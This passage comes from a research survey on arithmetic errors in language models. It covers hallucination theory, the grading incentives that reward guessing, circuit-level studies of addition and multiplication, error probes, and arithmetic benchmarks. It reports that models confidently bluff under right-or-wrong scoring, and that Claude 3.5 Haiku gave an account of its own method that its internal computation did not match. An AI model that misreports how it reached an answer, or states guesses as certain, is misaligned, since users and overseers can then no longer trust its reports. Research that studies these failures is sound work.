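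The paper's best-known prediction is about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The prediction doesn't carry over to arithmetic, because the same procedure gives every product, so a model can in principle learn to multiply numbers it has never seen together.

### Poor models and hard problems

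Kalai and colleagues use the term "poor model" for two situations that are more relevant to calculation. Either no model of the given type can represent the task, or a suitable model exists but training didn't produce it. They illustrate the first with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should continue with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common.

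Kalai and colleagues use counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK as their example from current models. DeepSeek-V3 got this wrong, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that R1 and V3 had similar training data and conclude that V3 is the poorer model for the task. They also consider that such questions may be rare in training text, but think this matters less because R1 can answer them.

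According to the circuit results, counting the Ds among eight letters is well within what one pass can compute, provided that the network has the letters. V3 had only the tokens and whatever it had learned about their spelling, while R1's written steps supplied the letters. "Poor model" is therefore an accurate label for this failure, but the theorem doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault.

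Some tasks are too hard for any efficient program. Kalai and colleagues use the example "What is the decryption of h?", where h is an encrypted message and the model doesn't have the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient classifier can tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. If there are a million possible messages, the model's advantage over guessing is 1% and δ is zero, the bound implies that the model gives a wrong decryption at least 98.9998% of the time. This assumes that the training text always contains the right decryption, so that a model which imitates the text closely will also give a decryption. Integer arithmetic and differentiation are not hard in this sense, because fast methods exist for both.

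Other writers have concluded that no language model can avoid hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey discussed in the previous section, cites the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A model that always answers yes or no to this question must therefore sometimes be wrong, but a model doesn't have to answer yes or no. Kalai and colleagues reply with a simple counterexample. A system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It would imitate human text poorly and therefore be badly calibrated as a base model, but a finished product doesn't have to imitate text well. In a talk about the paper, Kalai and colleagues went further and said that training after pretraining could in principle reduce hallucination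 to zero.

Kalai and colleagues also cite two papers that prove a trade-off, for broad classes of languages, between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. The trade-off matters less in calculation, where a narrow range is often enough. Someone who asks for an antiderivative needs only one correct formula, not every equivalent form.

### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

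These arguments don't explain why a model states a doubtful answer as if it were certain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is right with probability q can expect q points from answering and 0 from "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. In their formal version, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model's beliefs about which response is correct, because under any such beliefs at least one response has a positive chance of being right.

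Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each knows 60 of the answers and has a one in ten chance of guessing any of the others correctly. If one model abstains on the remaining 40 questions and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 64 on average. The guessing model ranks higher even though it gives an average of 36 wrong answers with no warning. Some graders increase the reward for guessing. Omni-MATH and MATH use language models to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long responses that are wrong.

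Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. (Multiplying by 1 − t gives q − qt − t + qt, or q − t.) With t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.

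| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and hallucination researchers had already studied such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise cautious models and models that guess more do best under different unstated penalties, and no model is best overall. They also propose changing established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside the many tests that reward guessing.

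In an exact symbolic task, a model can also check its result before deciding whether to answer or abstain. Suppose it is 60% sure of an antiderivative and can test it reliably by differentiating. With t = 0.75, it should answer if the formula passes and abstain if it fails, which raises its expected score from 0 to 0.6. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected score is 0.6 with or without the check, unless the model has time to find a better formula, because it gets no credit for discovering a mistake it can't fix.

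### From the optimal policy to real models

Guessing provably maximizes the score on a right-or-wrong test, and the rule for the threshold is also a theorem. The claim that finished models bluff because of this grading is a hypothesis about how developers build them. Kalai and colleagues emphasized it in the title of the later *Nature* version, which mentions evaluation but not pretraining. They are more cautious in OpenAI's summary of the work, where they write that hallucinations persist "partly" because of the incentives that evaluations set, and acknowledge that evaluations are not the direct cause.

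The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly circumstantial. Developers do report results on these tests. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included five prominent benchmarks of this type. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with questions from many fields, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%, so their stated confidence was far from their accuracy. Such errors would be expected if training rewarded bluffing or if models were bad at judging unfamiliar problems, and no comparison in the paper separates these explanations.

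Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can encourage guessing more directly than leaderboards do. Its reward is usually a right-or-wrong score, so the argument about optimal responses also applies to training. The argument doesn't establish how far training moves a model toward the optimal policy. An experiment that changed only the penalty for wrong answers would be better evidence than any survey of benchmarks.

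The remedy also depends on the model having a usable estimate of q. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models' answers and internal activity carried information about whether the answers were right, but a model that is confidently wrong about a factor of F will answer at any threshold. Their proposed standard, behavioral calibration, requires a model to answer when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstain otherwise, but the model need not state a percentage. An examiner can test this by repeating the questions at different thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

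Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. It penalizes a product with one wrong digit as heavily as a meaningless formula, and it has no category for an answer given with a warning. They defend it as an improvement on using only correct and incorrect. They also accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies between users.

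## Studies of how models calculate internally

A model can produce a correct sum by following a procedure or by matching a pattern, so researchers can rarely tell from outputs alone which of the surveys' proposed causes is at work. Interpretability researchers also examine activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

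In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and copies the activations of one component from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts from 158 toward 38, that component matters to the calculation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the correct last digit, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which map how features inside a network influence each other and the answer on a single prompt. The graph comes from a more readable substitute network, so the researchers check it by suppressing the same features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as predicted.

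### How models add short numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations. They chose numbers small enough to be single tokens (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B), so the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass. Using patching, they traced most of the calculation to MLP neurons in the middle and late layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation.

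Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, becomes active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even. For 226 − 68, rules for results between 150 and 180 and for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules would have to favor 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". Their automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%.

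They also looked at why the method fails. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rule neurons than the ones it got right, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. The comparison used only 50 problems of each kind.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly mechanism. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activations for a number a closely fit the formula

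helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair acts like the hand of a dial that goes round once every T numbers. On the dial with T = 10, the number 36 points to 6, and moving the hand on by 59 brings it to 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with T = 100, the same movement brings it to 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

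To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and then inserted the activations for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting values computed from the formula raised it by 7.21, while values from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices together at the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs do the addition itself, combining two helices into one, but they suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

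Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The answer is correct even though the estimate is off by 3, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate below 90 would favor 85.

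The same lookup feature is active outside plain sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature adds last digits and doesn't just store sums from textbooks.

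Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three-digit sums and differences without carries. They selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs in one column, then swapped those neurons' activations between problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the activations of the units neurons from the second sum are put into the first, the answer should become 573.

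In Llama 3 8B, swaps in addition changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The changes that occurred were mostly in the intended column, so the groups are real, but they control the answer much less often in the larger model.

### Whether the accounts fit together

The studies conflict most sharply over whether models calculate with a bag of unconnected rules, as Nikankin and colleagues concluded, or with a single algorithm, the Clock, as Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded. The choice of models can't explain the conflict, since both studies used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The two teams may be describing the same neurons in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons whose activity rises and falls with the sum in periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10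 responds alike to all sums with the same last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about last digits. Neither study matches the neurons one by one to check this. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

Baeumel and colleagues looked for such an overlap in a small qualitative comparison. They found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, as they would expect if the rules were parts of digit circuits. But in Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups, compared with the 1.5% that sufficed for Nikankin and colleagues. Part of this difference comes from the selection method, because a neuron can vary with the digits in a column without being needed for the answer.

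The digit circuits seem to differ from Claude's two paths in how they handle carries. Circuits that worked on each column independently would turn 36 + 59 into 85, so something has to supply the carried ten. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units circuit does this by inserting its activations from 347 + 415, which has a carry, into 347 + 231. The output moved mainly toward 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit, and much less toward 582, which also includes the carry. The units circuit therefore doesn't seem to pass on the carry. An estimate of the whole sum, as in Lindsey and colleagues, could provide it, but they studied a different model.

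It is plausible that models compute short sums by combining many imprecise signals about size and digits that jointly favor one answer, but this is not established. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), how language models carry out arithmetic is still an open question. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

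The accounts also cover a narrow range of models and calculations. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models studied are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, and one of them, GPT-J, dates from 2021. The numbers have two or three digits, and the models answer in a single pass, whereas current systems often write thousands of tokens before answering. The patching experiments of Nikankin and colleagues and of Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems that the model got right, so they are better evidence about how models reach correct answers than about how they make errors.

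### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete products. A network with 12 layers did no better. The numbers were already written in reverse, with the units first, so this remedy from the survey by Song and colleagues was not enough.

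The difficulty lies in the middle digits. Let s_k be the sum of the digit products that belong in column k, and r_(k−1) the carry from the column to its right. The running total is

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1).

Dividing ĉ_k by 10 gives the digit to write down as the remainder and the next carry as the quotient. In the earlier example of 347 × 628, the running total in the hundreds column is 79, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 7. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen digit products, and the network has to combine these from across the input. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency. The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between.

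Two changes to the training solved the problem. One was an existing method called implicit chain of thought, which starts with examples that include the written partial products and running sums. Each further round of training removes eight tokens from the start of this working, until only the question and the answer are left. The same small network then got every test problem right. Attention heads in its first layer combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier positions, and the second layer collects the relevant ones. Probes could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one with ordinary training.

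That observation suggested the other change, in which Bai and colleagues returned to training without written working but added an objective that made two attention heads predict the running total at each digit of the answer. Accuracy rose to 99%. The fix is specific to multiplication because it requires knowing which intermediate quantity matters and supplying its correct value in training.

The experiment separates what a network can represent from what it learns. The same design produced both nearly complete failure and perfect accuracy, so the design was not the obstacle. Kalai and colleagues describe this case, in which a suitable model exists but training doesn't find it. The claim that larger networks don't help is less secure, because Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, compared with 1% for their own networks.

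*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighboring values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. That is a fair point about multiplication, but a language model receives its numbers in a line, so it still has to connect distant digits or write out the steps.

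### What the model says about its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same estimate and last-digit lookup as before, with no sign of the procedure it had described.

The explanation derives 95 correctly but misreports how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in text, but developed its way of adding separately, as the network was adjusted to predict correct results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes more generally that an explanation given after the answer is a new computation, which may never use whatever produced the answer. A transcript doesn't show whether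 it did. Steps written before the answer, by contrast, become input for it, though whether a model relies on them depends on its training.

One traced sum can show that such a mismatch occurs, but not how often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations carry information about their behavior. On questions outside arithmetic, other models predicted a model's answers more accurately when they saw its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is compatible with the mismatch because someone who believed Claude's account of carrying would correctly predict its answer to most two-digit sums, but would look for its mistakes in the wrong place. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can be trained to describe their internal workings accurately.

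### Signs of an error in the activations

Language models can miss errors in sums that they can compute correctly. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions and had them judge whether each solution was valid. The sums were as easy as 5 + 8, and all four models could compute them without error. The models often detected the error when a solution gave 5 + 8 = 16 but then concluded that Jane had 13 apples. When the solution gave 16 in both places, Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected the error only 12% of the time.

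Patching showed that the judgment depends on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two stated results. The correct sum, which is needed to reject the solution, becomes readable only in higher layers, too late to be used in this comparison. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's detection of repeated errors improved by about 81 points.

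Probes can extract information about the correct answer that the model itself doesn't use. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. Probes on the late layers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the model's answer would be wrong (guessing would score 50% on the test set). Other probes recovered the correct first digit about as accurately, including when the model was about to output a different one.

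A probe might do this by reading the two operands and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by probing layer 5, where probes could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could not read the correct answer until much later layers, so they probably rely on the model's own calculation. Sun and colleagues think the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the model fails to turn into output.

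Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a source for this noise. They had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers and focused on carries, which account for most of its off-by-one digits. In their model, the network estimates a continuous quantity

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. If the neighboring columns add up to 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The network's estimate contains random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they do. At the ten-thousands digit, Φ is 1 for 49,999 + 1 and 0.9999 for 49,998 + 1. With that much noise, a network could hardly distinguish the two.

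If this is right, the activations contain no clear error signal. A probe for correctness reached 82% on Qwen3-4B, while a probe for the true digit reached 95%. Wen and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that the correctness probe detects closeness to a threshold. The probe would then be better at identifying risky sums than wrong answers, which could still help determine when a model should express doubt.

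Correcting errors has proved harder than detecting them. Wen and colleagues overrode the model's digit whenever it disagreed with their probes' estimates of the column sum and the carry, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate test, accuracy reached 96% when they replaced the probe's estimate of the carry with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they used the true column sum instead, so errors in the carry estimate limited accuracy more. Asking the model to redo a suspicious calculation helped little. Sun and colleagues fixed at most 21 of 178 detected errors this way, and Wen and colleagues fixed fewer than 0.1%.

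These detectors' accuracy figures also depend on test sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 sums right, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The probe flags 18 of the 20 errors but also 98 correct answers, so only about one in six flagged answers is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the detectors work beyond isolated sums. Sun and colleagues trained probes on plain addition, then applied them to word problems that Gemma solved in several written steps. The probes still identified wrong steps with about 85% accuracy. The problems involved only addition, and the model wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format. Sun and colleagues have only preliminary results for reasoning in ordinary prose, where a probe would first have to locate the calculation.

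## Controlled tests of arithmetic and step-by-step execution

A test that looks only at answers can include any commercial model, unlike most studies of activations. If the problems differ in a single property, such as the number of digits, the errors can still reveal a good deal about their cause. The results depend heavily on which model was tested and whether it could write out steps or run code.

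### Adding two long numbers

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, asked models only to add two numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, 10,000 in all, and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all released in 2024 or 2025. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution.

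Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Many of the wrong answers look like the sum of two misaligned numbers. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so a response that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match those of the shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time.

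The other common mistake is the close-carry error, in which a model gets the carry wrong when a column's sum is close to 10. In 352 + 247 = 599, the tens add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gets 699. In 364 + 241 = 605, the tens add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry gets 505.

| Model | Misalignments and close carries, as a share of mistakes | Usual shift in misalignments | Digits per token |
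|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | either direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

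The test measures calculation errors, not hallucinations in the narrow sense. The prompt doesn't let the model warn that its answer may be wrong, and the grading ignores any such warning. A response counts as correct if any number in it is correct, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes when the sum is 1234.

### Tokens and carries

Tokenization explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into chunks of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter chunk at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at lengths that are multiples of three. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 vary with number length in the same three-digit cycle. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, don't show this pattern.

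This is good evidence for the surveys' claim that tokenization matters, but it doesn't show that single-digit tokens are better. The models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Those models also differ from the others in training and design, so a fairer test would split the same numbers differently for the same model. Bie and colleagues cite such an experiment by Singh and Strouse (2024), in which using separators to split numbers into chunks from right to left made GPT-4 more accurate.

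Bie and colleagues used the carry errors to test the formula (1 − p)^n for compounding errors. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. For each model, they set p to match its error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries it got right before its first carry error. If each close carry has the same chance p of going wrong, the probability of getting exactly i right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts were often near this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

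Because p came from the same sums, the formula was bound to match each model's overall accuracy. The evidence for the formula is that the errors were spread over the positions roughly as it predicted. The counts stop at the first error, so they cannot show whether one mistake makes others more likely.

The noise model of Wen and colleagues, in which the network gets each carry by rounding down a noisy estimate of Φ, offers a reason why close carries are the weak point. A column adds up to 9, including any incoming carry, exactly when Φ for the next digit to the left is at least 0.9 and below 1. It adds up to 10 when Φ is at least 1 and below 1.1. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

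P(carry too low) = Q(δ/σ) and P(carry too high) = Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, a Φ of 0.95 produces a false carry about 16% of the time, but a Φ of 0.85 does so only about 0.1% of the time. This σ comes from one small model, so the rates needn't apply to the models in *AI-rithmetic*, but the clustering of errors in columns that add up to 9 or 10 is what the noise model predicts.

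*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measured one model's accuracy at several stages of post-training. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of equal length it didn't fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew.

Models from late 2026 can add far longer numbers. In *Sketchpad* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, both set to high reasoning, attempted 20 sums at each of five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits. Both got every sum right at the three shortest lengths. At 1,000 digits, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 of 20 right and Gemini 4 Argon got 9. A random 1,000-digit sum has about 200 close carries. If Claude Opus 5.5 erred only at these carries, its score of 17 out of 20 would correspond to about one error in 1,200 close carries.

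It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better models, because the test conditions also changed. The instruction "Write just the answer" tells models not to show their working in the reply, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they reply. Bie and colleagues do not give the reasoning settings in their description of the test.

### Multiplication

*Close enough?*, an October 2026 paper from the University of Bristol, examined whether carry noise also explains errors in multiplication. It tested five small open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Prompts took the form "47×36=", and the models could produce at most ten tokens, too few to write out the steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50.4%, Gemma 4 E2B 28.8% and Llama 3.2 3B 25.0%. Almost half the problems multiply two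 two-digit numbers, so these averages are a poor guide to accuracy on longer ones. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% right.

The noise model predicted the error rate for Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products less well than a flat line would. One likely reason is that carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column is 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8, which makes 170, so 17 is carried to the next column.

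Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had a different pattern. In the tens column, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% of random wrong digits. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, a wrong answer of 1,672 would be much more typical than 1,682. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one. The parity pattern fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers partly with a dial of period 2, which would track parity separately from the exact digit. The pattern may be specific to Qwen models. It was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma, whose low accuracy makes any pattern harder to find.

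Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the form of the question as well as its difficulty. They presented 10,000 products as text and as images, and to some models as audio. To measure difficulty they defined

C = (total number of digits) × (number of digits that are not zero).

This gives 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 4 × 3 = 12 for 47 × 60. If neither number contains a zero, two three-digit numbers give 36 and two four-digit numbers give 64.

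Accuracy fell steeply as C grew. With ordinary numerals in text, the fitted curves for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-30B drop to 50% at a C of 51 to 53. Those for GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-VL-235B reach 50% at 69 to 74, a little above the C for two four-digit numbers. Balter and colleagues report that C explains more than half the variation in results. This holds for most of the models, but for Qwen3-VL-235B it explains 35% to 38%.

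The form of the question mattered less. Audio made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Images of numbers spelled out in words were the hardest form for some models, and lowered Grok 4.20's 50% point from 70 to 51. Misreading can explain few of the errors, because in a separate check models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with no errors up to C = 100. It began to fail only near 360, on products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour for each form of the test, while the others took minutes. By November 2026, other models had passed that limit. In *Sketchpad*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 120 of their products right, including products of two 20-digit numbers, for which C is well over 1,000.

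### The influence of likely answers

The answer to a random sum or product looks much like any other string of digits. In many other exact tasks, some answers are far more probable as text than others, which can lead a model to give a probable but wrong answer.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". The decoding rule is the same for every message, so a program that applied it would do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, but the models did better on likely ones. When the message differed slightly from a more natural sentence, they tended to produce the natural one, and GPT-4 sometimes replaced the message with a well-known saying such as "We are what we repeatedly do". The outputs also often contained words about ciphers and decoding,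 apparently because the instructions did.

Written reasoning reduced the effect of answer probability but did not remove it. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) sorted words into five groups by probability and encoded them with all 25 possible shifts, to separate the effect of a likely answer from that of a difficult shift. Chain of thought raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed far from perfect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones.

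These results are the clearest support for the hypothesis that models match patterns, because the rule stays fixed while only the probability of the answer changes. They also suggest why a model might return a textbook formula when asked for an integral with one extra constant. All the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) applied a related idea to newer models, though not to calculation. Each question in its main test describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Two separate questions per item tested recall of the deciding facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both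 correctly for 76% of items but still gave the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, most errors disappeared.

Hu and colleagues argue that such errors occur when an association that is common in the training text overrides the one the question calls for. Their theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A simple preference for famous names can't explain the errors, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific links between people and their awards, institutions or fields cause the errors, but they could not measure how often these links occur in the training text.

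For exact calculation, the useful part of the experiment by Hu and colleagues is that it asks for the relevant facts separately. If a model can differentiate e^(Fx) on request but drops the factor of F in a longer problem, it has failed to apply a rule it can use. The experiment makes it plausible that such failures are common, but showing this would require repeating it with formulas.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

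The best-known test of long step-by-step execution uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and N disks stacked in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this and three other puzzles. A program checked every move. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size (around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi). Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful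 difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have limits in exact computation and fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

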